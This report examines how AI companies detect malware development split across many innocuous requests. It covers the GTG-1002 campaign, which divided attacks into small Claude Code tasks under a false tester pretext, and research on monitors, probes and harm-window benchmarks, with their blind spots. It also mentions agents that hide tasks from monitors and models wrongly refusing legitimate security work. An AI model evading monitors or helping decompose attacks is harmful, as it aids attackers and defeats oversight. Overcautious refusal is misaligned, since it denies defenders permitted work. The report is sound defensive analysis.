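In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group automated most of the work with Claude Code. The operation relied mainly on publicly available security tools and involved little custom malware, but it is the most detailed published example of decomposition by a threat actor.

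The group built software that divided an attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the attack, combined the results and selected the next step, so no session needed to contain the whole plan. The operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity companies doing defensive tests. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

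Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave Congress more details in testimony in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The group used a network of many accounts, each handling parts of the attacks on different targets. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. It used several detection systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which security teams write to recognise known patterns in files or text. One of these systems prompted staff to investigate immediately.

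The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its staff used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. To attribute the activity, Anthropic considered the network that the group used to hide its location, its choice of targets and its operators' working hours. According to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security record, the operators kept to a Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese public holidays.

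GTG-1002 is good evidence that investigators can reconstruct a decomposed operation from separate sessions and accounts, but weaker evidence that they could do the same for malware developed slowly. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at rates of several operations per second, which is conspicuous whatever the requests contain. Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. Throughout the campaign, Claude also wrote detailed files for the group that listed stolen passwords and recorded the progress of each attack. A developer who asks for one function a week produces neither a burst of traffic nor files like these.

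Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts were involved, which system detected the campaign or how investigators linked the accounts. After the campaign, it was still researching ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts, so it presumably did not consider the problem solved. The problem has since become more common. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026).

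### Whether bans work

ScopeCreep is the best argument against relying on bans. Its developer was already discarding each account after one conversation, so a ban could do little more than interrupt the work until the developer registered another.

Other cases also suggest that determined people return or switch services. OpenAI reported that a likely Russian influence operation had come back after an earlier disruption. It also linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to people it had disrupted the year before. Both cases involved political propaganda, not malware, but switching services is not obviously harder for malware developers. The Chinese-language malware group was already researching what it could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model.

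AI developers reply that a ban is only one result of an investigation. They can also use the case to improve their monitors, and can share indicators (traces such as web addresses or file characteristics) that help others recognise the same operation. In several of the cases above, they took measures that could affect people other than the banned user or limit the harm from code already written.

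| Developer | Case | Measure beyond the ban | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accounts potentially linked to North Korea | Submitted the addresses of unknown programs to an online scanning service | Several security vendors now reliably detect the programs |
| OpenAI | ScopeCreep | Worked with the code host to take down the malicious repository | The host removed it; OpenAI thinks this may have limited the harm |
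| Anthropic | GTG-5004 | Introduced new ways to detect users uploading, modifying or generating malware | None |
| Anthropic | GTG-2002 | Began developing a tailored classifier and another detection method, and shared indicators | None |
| Anthropic | GTG-1002 | Improved its cyber classifiers and notified industry partners | None |

The reply is convincing where someone outside the AI company could act on the information. Antivirus products that recognise a program protect people even if its developer opens new accounts, at least until the developer changes the program enough to avoid detection. The automatic bans in October 2024 are another example, because Anthropic could not have made them without indicators that other companies had published. OpenAI also credited Anthropic's public reporting with helping it connect the two propaganda operations.

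There is much less evidence for better classifiers. Anthropic has reported building them, but with these cases it published no figures for how many later attempts they caught or how many harmless programmers they flagged. What it has published doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one ransomware seller's requests would recognise the next seller or only the same habits in the same person.

The objection and the reply mostly concern different people. Bans probably do little to stop a capable malware developer who expects to lose accounts, and somewhat more to stop a novice such as the one in the March 2025 report, who depended on the service and may not have known where else to go. In either case, the information from an investigation can protect potential victims. A ban can also make investigation harder, because if the person moves to another service, any evidence of their later work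 will be there, and if they move to an open-weight model, they may leave no record that any AI developer can examine. It still seems right to ban people once the evidence is strong, since continuing to supply a known ransomware seller would be hard to defend. But the larger benefit probably comes from what investigators learn and share, so a quick ban is a poor substitute for an investigation.

To measure how well bans work, an AI developer would need to report how often banned people return, how long they take to resume work, and how much new monitors catch. OpenAI and Anthropic published none of these figures with the cases described here.

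### Successes chosen for publication

The published cases also cannot show what share of malware developers the companies catch. Anthropic chose the examples in its March 2025 report because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, and said it had left out other activity. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but this total includes scams and influence operations. The reports contain no estimate of missed cases and no count of harmless users flagged, so nobody can calculate recall or a false positive rate from them. Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts is much larger, but it also covers only users the company had already caught.

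The selection of published cases probably makes malicious intent look easier to establish than it usually is. Many of these cases include evidence that leaves little room for an innocent explanation, such as phishing emails, advertisements on a criminal forum or a match with an earlier investigation. A developer who asks for ordinary components and never reveals their purpose is harder to catch and would make a poor case study, because investigators would have little evidence that the person was building malware.

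## Monitors that follow one conversation, 2025 to 2026

Since mid-2025, several groups have tested conversation-level monitors on simulated conversations. The researchers know which of these conversations are harmful, so they can measure how many the monitors miss, which they can't do from published bans. Unlike Clio and usage summaries, these monitors judge a conversation while it is still going on, so a service could use them to stop a reply or an agent's next action. To be useful for this, they have to flag the right conversations at the right time.

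### Malware requested over several turns

*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models refuse to help with malware. Its benchmark covers 13 kinds of malware, including ransomware, keyloggers and backdoors that give an outsider hidden access to a machine. The researchers had language models write openly malicious requests, rewrite them as jailbreaks, and split them into 3,601 conversations of up to five smaller tasks. In one simple example, a user asks for code that lists the folders in a directory and then for code that deletes folders.

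Every turn in these conversations has a label on a four-step scale from benign to malicious. The label describes the risk of the whole conversation up to that point, so a harmless-looking request can get a high-risk label because of earlier turns.

When the task arrived in pieces, the refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 54 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight coding model. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

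Further training on the benchmark raised the Qwen model's average refusal rate from 49% to about 80%, while its score on ordinary programming exercises hardly changed. But every request in the refusal tests was malicious, and the exercises had nothing to do with security, so neither test measured how often the retrained model would refuse someone who writes antivirus software or tests a client's defences.

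Zhou and colleagues studied malware specifically, but they measured the model's refusals and did not test a separate monitor. The monitor tests below use cyberattacks in general, or various harmful tasks, as a proxy for malware development.

### Rereading the requests at every turn

In June 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Each time the user sends a request, a second language model reads it together with all the earlier ones and estimates whether they serve a harmful goal. When a user sends the third request of a ransomware project, the monitor evaluates it with the first two, which a stateless classifier does not receive.

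DecomposedHarm, a human-checked dataset built to test the monitor, contains harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into requests that look harmless on their own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reuses part of the dataset, with 582 harmful sequences and 583 benign ones. The harmful sequences in this part have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. Each is labeled with the request at which the goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of the 582.

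Chen and colleagues counted any flag at or before the marked request as a success. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but a monitor scores no better for waiting for evidence. One that flagged every conversation at the first request would have perfect recall, and its failure would show only in its false positives.

They reported in 2025 that sequential monitors still worked well on cheap models, and that mixing unrelated harmless requests into a sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues reran their prompts in 2026 using Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. The simplest prompt reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a harmful conversation above a harmless one) of 0.945. Asking the model to reason step by step raised this to 0.958. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message reached 0.904.

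The benefit of memory is clearer at a fixed false positive rate. When at most 10% of harmless conversations were flagged, the monitor without memory missed about 22% of the harmful ones, while the monitor using the simplest sequential prompt missed about 6%.

Rereading gets expensive as a conversation grows. If it has *N* messages of *L* tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything at every message, it reads

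*L* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *L* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2 tokens.

Over 20 messages of 500 tokens, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each message processes 105,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for a stateless classifier that reads each message once. Doubling the conversation to 40 messages roughly quadruples the monitor's total, to 410,000. Pramod and colleagues note that the difference is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor need not run at every message. Step-by-step reasoning adds tokens because the monitor writes ten to a hundred times as much. Using a smaller model saves money, and on DecomposedHarm the loss in detection performance was modest. Monitors that reread the conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even on a model with 2 billion parameters.

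More history can also make a monitor worse. In tests of agents doing simulated bank transfers, *Paranoid Monitors* found that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. According to Pramod and colleagues, monitors that simply received more history failed, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught the agent. Both experiments tested agents that deceive their operators, not users who deceive a service. But a long coding session can exceed 30,000 tokens, so malware monitors are worth testing for the same failure.

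### Checking the reply before the user sees it

The original sequential monitor reads only the user's requests. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, object that the same requests can lead to very different outcomes. The conversation may stay harmless if the model gives general guidance, but the user may have everything they need if it supplies the missing technical details. A monitor without access to the replies must treat both conversations alike, so it will either block some harmless ones or miss some harmful ones.

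Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation so far, the new request and the model's draft reply, and then passes or blocks the draft. Its target is the first turn at which the conversation would give a capable person enough information to achieve a harmful goal. For a goal *g*, Shen and colleagues define this turn as

*t*\* = min { *t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1 }

where *x*ₜ is everything TurnGate sees at turn *t*, and Suff is 1 if that information is sufficient for *g* and 0 if it is not. If the information never becomes sufficient, or the user has no harmful goal, *t*\* is infinite and the monitor should never block.

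Suppose *t*\* is 6. Blocking at turn 6 withholds the last piece the user needs. Blocking at turn 4 refuses two replies that would not have completed the harm, and blocking at turn 7 is too late. The training objective rewards blocking at exactly *t*\* and letting harmless conversations finish without a block. It penalises false alarms, missed turns and early blocks, though the penalty for an early block can shrink as the block gets closer to *t*\*.

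Training this way requires conversations in which *t*\* is already known. Shen and colleagues produced them with an attacking program that chose each question based on the previous answers and backtracked when the model refused. After each reply, an evaluator checked whether the program had enough information. The dataset has 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical language. The harmful conversations pursue only 400 goals, with 20 attempts at each, so they are less varied than 8,000 unrelated conversations would be.

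The researchers trained TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They report that it detected harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors, rarely refused harmless users, and also worked against other attacking programs and with other target models.

The cybersecurity conversations resemble malware development more closely than DecomposedHarm does, but the harmless ones have safe, exploratory aims. A professional tester could hold the same conversation as an attacker, and no monitor can distinguish the two if the text is identical. Shen and colleagues could label these cases because they knew each user's goal, which a service does not know.

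TurnGate, the monitor in *One Turn Too Late*, reads each draft reply before it is delivered, so the user has to wait for the check. The monitor in *THRD* (2026) evaluates each reply after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn. The justification is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a harmful task. This may be true early in a malware project, but it is a poor assumption for the reply that contains the last working component.

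*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that an agent's response can write files or run code before another system examines it, so even checking a finished reply may be too late. The paper therefore tries to flag a conversation before the model replies, even though it then cannot use evidence that would appear only in the reply.

A service also has to explain its blocks to the people affected. *SpecGuard* (2026) criticises existing monitors, including TurnGate, for leaving their definition of a violation implicit. It proposes written rules that a program can check against the order of events in a conversation. A wrongly blocked programmer could at least dispute a written rule, although it would be hard to write one that separates ransomware from backup software.

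### Probes inside the model

Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive, and could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from a language model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the only extra cost is running the probe.

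*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by learned weights to score the token, then averages the scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the input.

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs. A harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 5 has an average of 5 on its own. If 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1 follow it, the average falls to almost exactly −1. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but it still spreads that weight across the whole input, so a huge amount of harmless text can still dilute the signal.

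Kramár and colleagues tried two main changes. MultiMax probes use the highest token score instead of an average, so harmless text cannot lower the result. The other design averages scores within a sliding window of 10 tokens and uses the highest window average. A short harmful passage can still score high, but one odd token is less likely to raise an alarm.

The probes were tested on synthetic attack conversations and on requests padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. Percentages in the second and fourth columns are missed-attack rates, and those in the third and fifth are false-positive rates.

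| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
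| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

An ordinary attention probe, judged by its highest token score, caught every long attack but flagged nearly half of the long harmless inputs. When an input has hundreds of thousands of tokens, some harmless ones will probably score highly by chance. Training on long inputs worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe got similar results on long inputs without that cost. The researchers chose it for further tests because its overall error rate was significantly lower than those of the standard probes they compared it with.

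It did much worse on conversations. It missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training included such conversations, and flagged more than a tenth of the harmless security discussions. In a very long input, the monitor mostly has to find one harmful passage, while in a conversation it may have to connect several passages that look harmless separately.

The probe may perform worse on decomposed malware than even these figures indicate. The multi-turn attacks began with benign or ambiguous requests but ended with explicitly malicious ones, so the probe could succeed by recognising the final request. A malware developer whose requests are never explicitly malicious would be harder to catch.

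*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) may explain some of the misses. It found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often differ from those for a single prompt, so a probe trained mainly on single prompts could be detecting the wrong pattern. Harmful conversations also became easier to separate from harmless ones as they went on, so probes designed for whole conversations might do better.

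Combining a probe with a language model gives a better balance of cost and accuracy. The probe clears inputs that score low, flags those that score high, and passes the rest to the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

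The error rate in these comparisons depends on how Kramár and colleagues weighted different mistakes. When setting thresholds, they gave a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a false positive on a harmless security request less than half the weight of a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when most users never ask about security, but it means that security professionals will be wrongly flagged more often. Google has since used the findings in probes that run on Gemini.

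### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built their benchmark to test whether monitors flag harm at a useful moment. It has about 6,200 transcripts of conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools:

- 1,165 come from DecomposedHarm, of which 582 are harmful and 583 benign.
- Another 582 are versions of the harmful ones with unrelated benign requests mixed in.
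- In 1,644, the agent starts on a harmful task and then refuses to continue.
- The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which something the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions from an attacker. The agent follows them in 1,881 of these and refuses in 947.

In each harmful transcript, the researchers mark a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the user's overall goal, or the attacker's goal in a prompt injection. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

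The main example is a 72-message conversation about a phishing operation. The user wants to steal a company's financial data and asks for help in steps, mixed with unrelated requests.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for the company's employee portal | Too early |
| 14 | Drafts an email asking employees for their login details | Too early |
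| 25 | Commits to sending the email to employees | Useful, as the window opens |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | Useful |
| 67 | Commits to emailing the financial data to the attacker | Useful |
| 68 | Makes the request that sends the data | Useful, as the window closes |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Too late |

At message 1, the agent has done only what an ordinary employee might ask for, so a block would be a guess. At message 25, a block can still protect everyone at the company. By message 71, the attacker has the data, and a flag can only help investigators. Even before message 71, a later flag protects less. One at message 67 would save the financial data but come after employees had given up their passwords.

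The verdict on message 14 is more debatable. Pramod and colleagues treat it as too early because an unsent draft has harmed nobody, but many services would want to stop an agent from writing a phishing email. The rule is even harder to apply to malware, where a finished program is often all the user wants from the agent. The user can run the code elsewhere, so the agent may never commit to an attack in the conversation. TurnGate's target fits malware better, because the moment to block is the delivery of the last necessary information.

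The example's window of 44 messages is unusually wide. The median is 10 messages for decomposition and 2 for prompt injection, where the agent typically announces the harmful action and then immediately takes it.

### How a monitor can rank well and flag at the wrong time

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were language models with different instructions. The other three used two models trained as safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 (with two sets of rules) and Qwen3Guard. Most monitors scored suspicion from 1 to 10 as a transcript unfolded, and the first score to reach a chosen threshold counted as the first flag.

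AUC doesn't measure when that flag occurs, because it depends only on the highest score in each transcript. Suppose a monitor gives every harmful transcript a 9 at message 1 and never gives a harmless one more than 5. Its AUC is a perfect 1, even if every flag comes long before the agent does anything harmful.

This problem was milder in actual monitors. These results are for decomposition, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and false positives capped at 10% of harmless transcripts.

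| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the conversation so far | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a first model selects from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
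| The harmfulness of the user's goal, with the simplest 2025 prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

The monitor with the highest AUC was among the worst at timing. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test transcripts. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

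However, some of the early flags were only slightly early. The monitor that judged the whole conversation often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment. Blocking the conversation there would stop the harmful action with almost no loss to the user. After the researchers adjusted for this, the whole-conversation monitor performed about as well as the one that judged the agent's actions. They also tried counting flags up to four messages before the window as well timed, which raised the scores of the five monitors they compared by 14 to 27 points.

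The researchers examined 21 early flags and found only one in which nothing harmful had appeared yet. Most concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email. A person reviewing the conversation would probably welcome these early warnings, but an automatic block would also stop people whose preparations never lead to harm. The benchmark is therefore a stricter test of blocking than of finding cases for review.

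The permitted false positive rate is a bigger problem for either use. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier illustration, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct, even with 95% recall. A service would need a much stricter threshold, which would probably lower recall.

On the prompt-injection transcripts, the monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged the intent of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. An agent that emails private data to a stranger is doing something visibly wrong, whatever the user asked for. Malware development offers fewer such signs, because the agent is usually writing code, and the same code may have a legitimate purpose.

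### When the agent refuses

Monitors can raise false alarms when an agent refuses to take a harmful step. Pramod and colleagues took harmful transcripts and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts on most models. The monitor that judged the whole conversation scored the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on every model except the smallest.

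The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. This is right for a system that blocks replies, as there is nothing left to block. But an account-level monitor could use the flags as evidence about later requests, as in OpenAI's case of the developer who asked for a keylogger. A service could therefore record the flags without interrupting the conversation.

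### How far the transcripts resemble malware projects

In the decomposition transcripts, one Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and made up the results of its tool calls. Pramod and colleagues also gave the model the harmful goal to help it interpret ambiguous requests, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for the relevant step. They corrected for this by marking when each harm window opened, but the simulated agent still had much more information than a real assistant has when a user asks it for one ordinary function.

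The labels marking where each decomposition window opens are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 assigned them, and the timing results leave out 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful transcripts because it found no concretely harmful action in them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, independently checked 40 transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, even though both models had the full transcript. Some of a monitor's apparent timing errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

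The transcripts are also fixed, so the user never changes tactics after a refusal or a block. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on their benchmark don't show whether a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary. TurnGate's test was more realistic in this respect because its simulated attackers adapted to the model's replies, although they too were programs pursuing goals the researchers supplied.

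A better test of malware monitors would use complete coding projects, some malicious and some from legitimate security work, with harmful cases as rare as they are on a real service. AI companies have the records to build one, but privacy and the risk of publishing working malware would make it hard to share. The test would also need projects that continue across several chats, because even a monitor with perfect timing would have had only one small improvement to judge in each of the ScopeCreep developer's accounts, unless the service linked them.

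## Verified access, wrongful blocks and privacy, early 2026

An AI service that flags a conversation has to decide what to do about the user, while researchers testing a monitor can just score the flag as right or wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published more detail about these decisions. Both companies block some requests in real time and restrict accounts that look risky, and both lift some of these blocks for security professionals who prove their identity.

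### What the live checks look for

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would make large-scale attacks easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides cyber activity into three categories.

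| Category | Examples | How the model should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or legitimate security work that could plausibly help an attacker | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploits, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning | Help as far as possible without the riskiest information |
| Harmful action | Working malware, password theft or destroying data on other people's systems | Refuse |

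The high-risk category roughly covers what OpenAI earlier called the "gray zone" of dual-use requests. OpenAI accepts that experts may disagree about which category a request belongs in.

A two-stage monitor runs alongside the model. A fast classifier checks whether a prompt or reply relates to cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model categorizes it and assesses whether it is safe to show the user. OpenAI can block the exchange or send the request to a weaker model, which was GPT-5.2 according to *Cyber Safety*, its page for developers.

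A malware project split into smaller requests could get past both stages. The fast classifier might classify a request for a function that encrypts a folder as ordinary programming and not pass it to the reasoning model. Even if it did, the reasoning model would probably rate the request low-risk unless something else in the conversation revealed its purpose. OpenAI lists this kind of decomposition among the remaining risks and calls it "under-studied".

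OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The model caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the replies that it should have flagged. Its precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for replies, so about three in four flagged replies were false alarms. OpenAI chose high recall knowing that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work. Precision on live traffic could be quite different, because most requests there are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer.

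A correct flag can fall on a user who isn't malicious. OpenAI counts a flag as correct whenever the monitor recognises high-risk dual use, and a penetration tester (someone whom a company hires to attack its own systems) may need that kind of help. Where such testers are among the users, the share of flags that fall on people with bad intentions must be lower than the precision figure.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its live safeguards. In July 2026 it blocked ransomware development and mass data theft for everyone, with no self-service way to lift the block. It also blocked exploit work and the development of offensive tools by default, but defenders could apply for an exemption.

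OpenAI later added a check that can interrupt a reply, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra, the company's flagship model, was released in September 2026 and was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In higher-risk uses, classifiers similar to Google's probes monitor Astra's activations. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the reply pauses while another check examines it, then resumes or stops for good. Most users never have to wait, as they would if a monitor held back every reply until it had finished reading it.

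### What counts against an account

A flag can also affect an account after the conversation ends, because OpenAI keeps a running assessment of each account's risk, partly by counting strikes. A flagged Codex session triggers further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, review by a person. The analysis covers how much harm the account could do and what the user seems to intend. Dual-use work can count against a user if it escalates towards something harmful or if they repeatedly try to chain exploits.

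Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to verify their identity, or remove access to its most capable cyber features. It suspends or bans accounts in the most worrying cases.

An account's record can also change how Astra behaves. If OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept, and the monitors read more context. This is a sensible use of account history because OpenAI can make the next component harder to get without being certain that the user is malicious. However, the monitors read the extra context only after an account has attracted suspicion, and someone who asks only for ordinary components may never attract any.

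Strikes also accumulate faster for people who do a lot of security work. As an invented example, suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless security sessions, each independently, and three flags lead to a restriction. A researcher with 200 sessions a month would get four wrongful flags on average, and would have about a 76% chance of getting at least three. Someone with five sessions would have a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. A simple count of flags would mostly measure how much security work people do, so it matters a great deal that OpenAI also uses other evidence about intent.

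A service can restrict the whole account or only the suspicious request. When OpenAI introduced rerouting, affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, because verification would not suit everyone. Request-level checks are less disruptive for a programmer who sets off one false alarm and then goes back to building a website. They give up some protection against malware development split across several requests, unless OpenAI still keeps the account's history and acts on it when the evidence is strong.

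A ban can also affect people who share an account. Many companies build products on OpenAI's API and send all their customers' requests through it. They can attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI restrict one suspected malware developer without cutting off the whole product. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may have to limit the company's access temporarily while someone reviews the activity.

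### The people caught by mistake

Complaints about Anthropic's blocks became public in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun refusing exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had helped with only days before. Tim Becker, a researcher, tried to resume several exploit projects and got the same error each time. Exploit development is high-risk dual use by any definition, so Anthropic may have intended these blocks, even if they interrupted legitimate research.

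The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a plainer mistake. Its author asked Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Claude Code blocked the question as prohibited cyber content.

Malware analysts' work can look especially similar to malware development. They upload malicious code, ask how it hides and sometimes modify it to study its behavior. After banning the ransomware seller GTG-5004, Anthropic introduced ways to detect users who upload, modify or generate malware, and the first two can be part of an analyst's job. Students may ask the same questions without an employer or published record they can point to as an explanation.

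These stories show that wrongful blocks happen, but people who complain in public are a poor sample for estimating how often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI expected its measures to affect only a small portion of traffic. Both claims could be true, because security work is such a small part of all traffic that blocking half of it might barely change the overall block rate.

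OpenAI's own tests give a better idea of the burden on defenders. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating one with standard access, and 92% with verified access. For authorised attack simulations, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI deliberately withholds such help from unverified users, so these are not false positive rates, but they do mean that an honest tester without verification has little use for the model in this part of the job.

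People can contest some of these decisions. OpenAI invites Codex users to report mistaken rerouting with a feedback command, and Codex shows them when it has switched models. Anthropic appears to offer approved customers a form to dispute a particular block. Fintable (2026) published an email, signed by Anthropic's Safeguards team, with an invitation for a customer to submit details for review and a warning that ransomware development stays blocked even for approved customers.

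The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a faster remedy. Claude blocked its author in the morning, the author applied for verified access, and Anthropic approved the application that afternoon. This one quick approval is encouraging, but it isn't quite an appeal, because the researcher got it by proving their identity and Anthropic did not have to decide whether the original block had been wrong.

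### How security professionals get verified

Since October 2026 Anthropic's scheme has had three levels of access, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploits and offensive tools | 75 |
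| Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems, such as power grids | Research into the highest-severity techniques | 25 |

The application works as follows:

1. The applicant chooses to verify as an individual or an organisation. Free accounts are not eligible.
2. Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
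3. The applicant describes their security work. Organisations confirm that they have certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of professional testing.
4. Anthropic reviews the application. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has lengthened the second. It reviews Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target.
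5. On most business products, an administrator then switches on the access for particular teams.

Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

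The rules favour established firms. A student with a paid account can apply for Defense Access, but no individual can get Red Team Access, even to learn skills that employers will expect. A small testing firm can qualify with a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without that or similar proof, it needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, which excludes people who work alone. Firms also need separate approval to use the access for clients.

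Some applicants may be refused for reasons unrelated to their conduct. According to an earlier October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, including whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

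OpenAI launched its equivalent on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The scheme is now also known as Daybreak. An individual goes through these steps:

1. They sign in and verify their identity. OpenAI accepts only adults, so a school student preparing for a hacking competition cannot join.
2. They turn on stronger account security.
3. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, what they plan to do and whether they can help improve security more widely. Approval is not automatic.
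4. If approved, they can do the work their level allows on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI continues to monitor them.

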